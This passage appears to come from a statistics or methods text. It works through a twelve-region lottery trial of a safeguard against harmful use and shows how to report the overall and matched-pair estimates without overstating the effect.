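To get both estimates, the company has to keep A and B in the lottery. In a one-month trial, this allows an average of 350 incidents that the company could have prevented by switching the safeguard on in both regions at once. If the rule for dropping pairs uses only baseline data, the narrower, ten-region estimate is the same as if A and B had never taken part.

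Suppose the lottery gives the safeguard to A, C, E, G, I and K, and the company announces:

> The safeguard reduces harmful use by 30%.

A corrected version would be:

> Across all twelve regions, the safeguard reduced harmful use by an estimated 20% (95% interval 8% to 32%). In the ten regions with a close match, which had 46% of baseline incidents, the estimated reduction was 30% (11% to 50%). We decided before the draw to report both figures, because regions A and B differed by 1,000 incidents in the baseline month.

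If A and B had never entered the lottery, the company would have to replace the first sentence. It could say that the overall reduction is between 14% and 68%, provided the safeguard did not increase harmful use in A and B.
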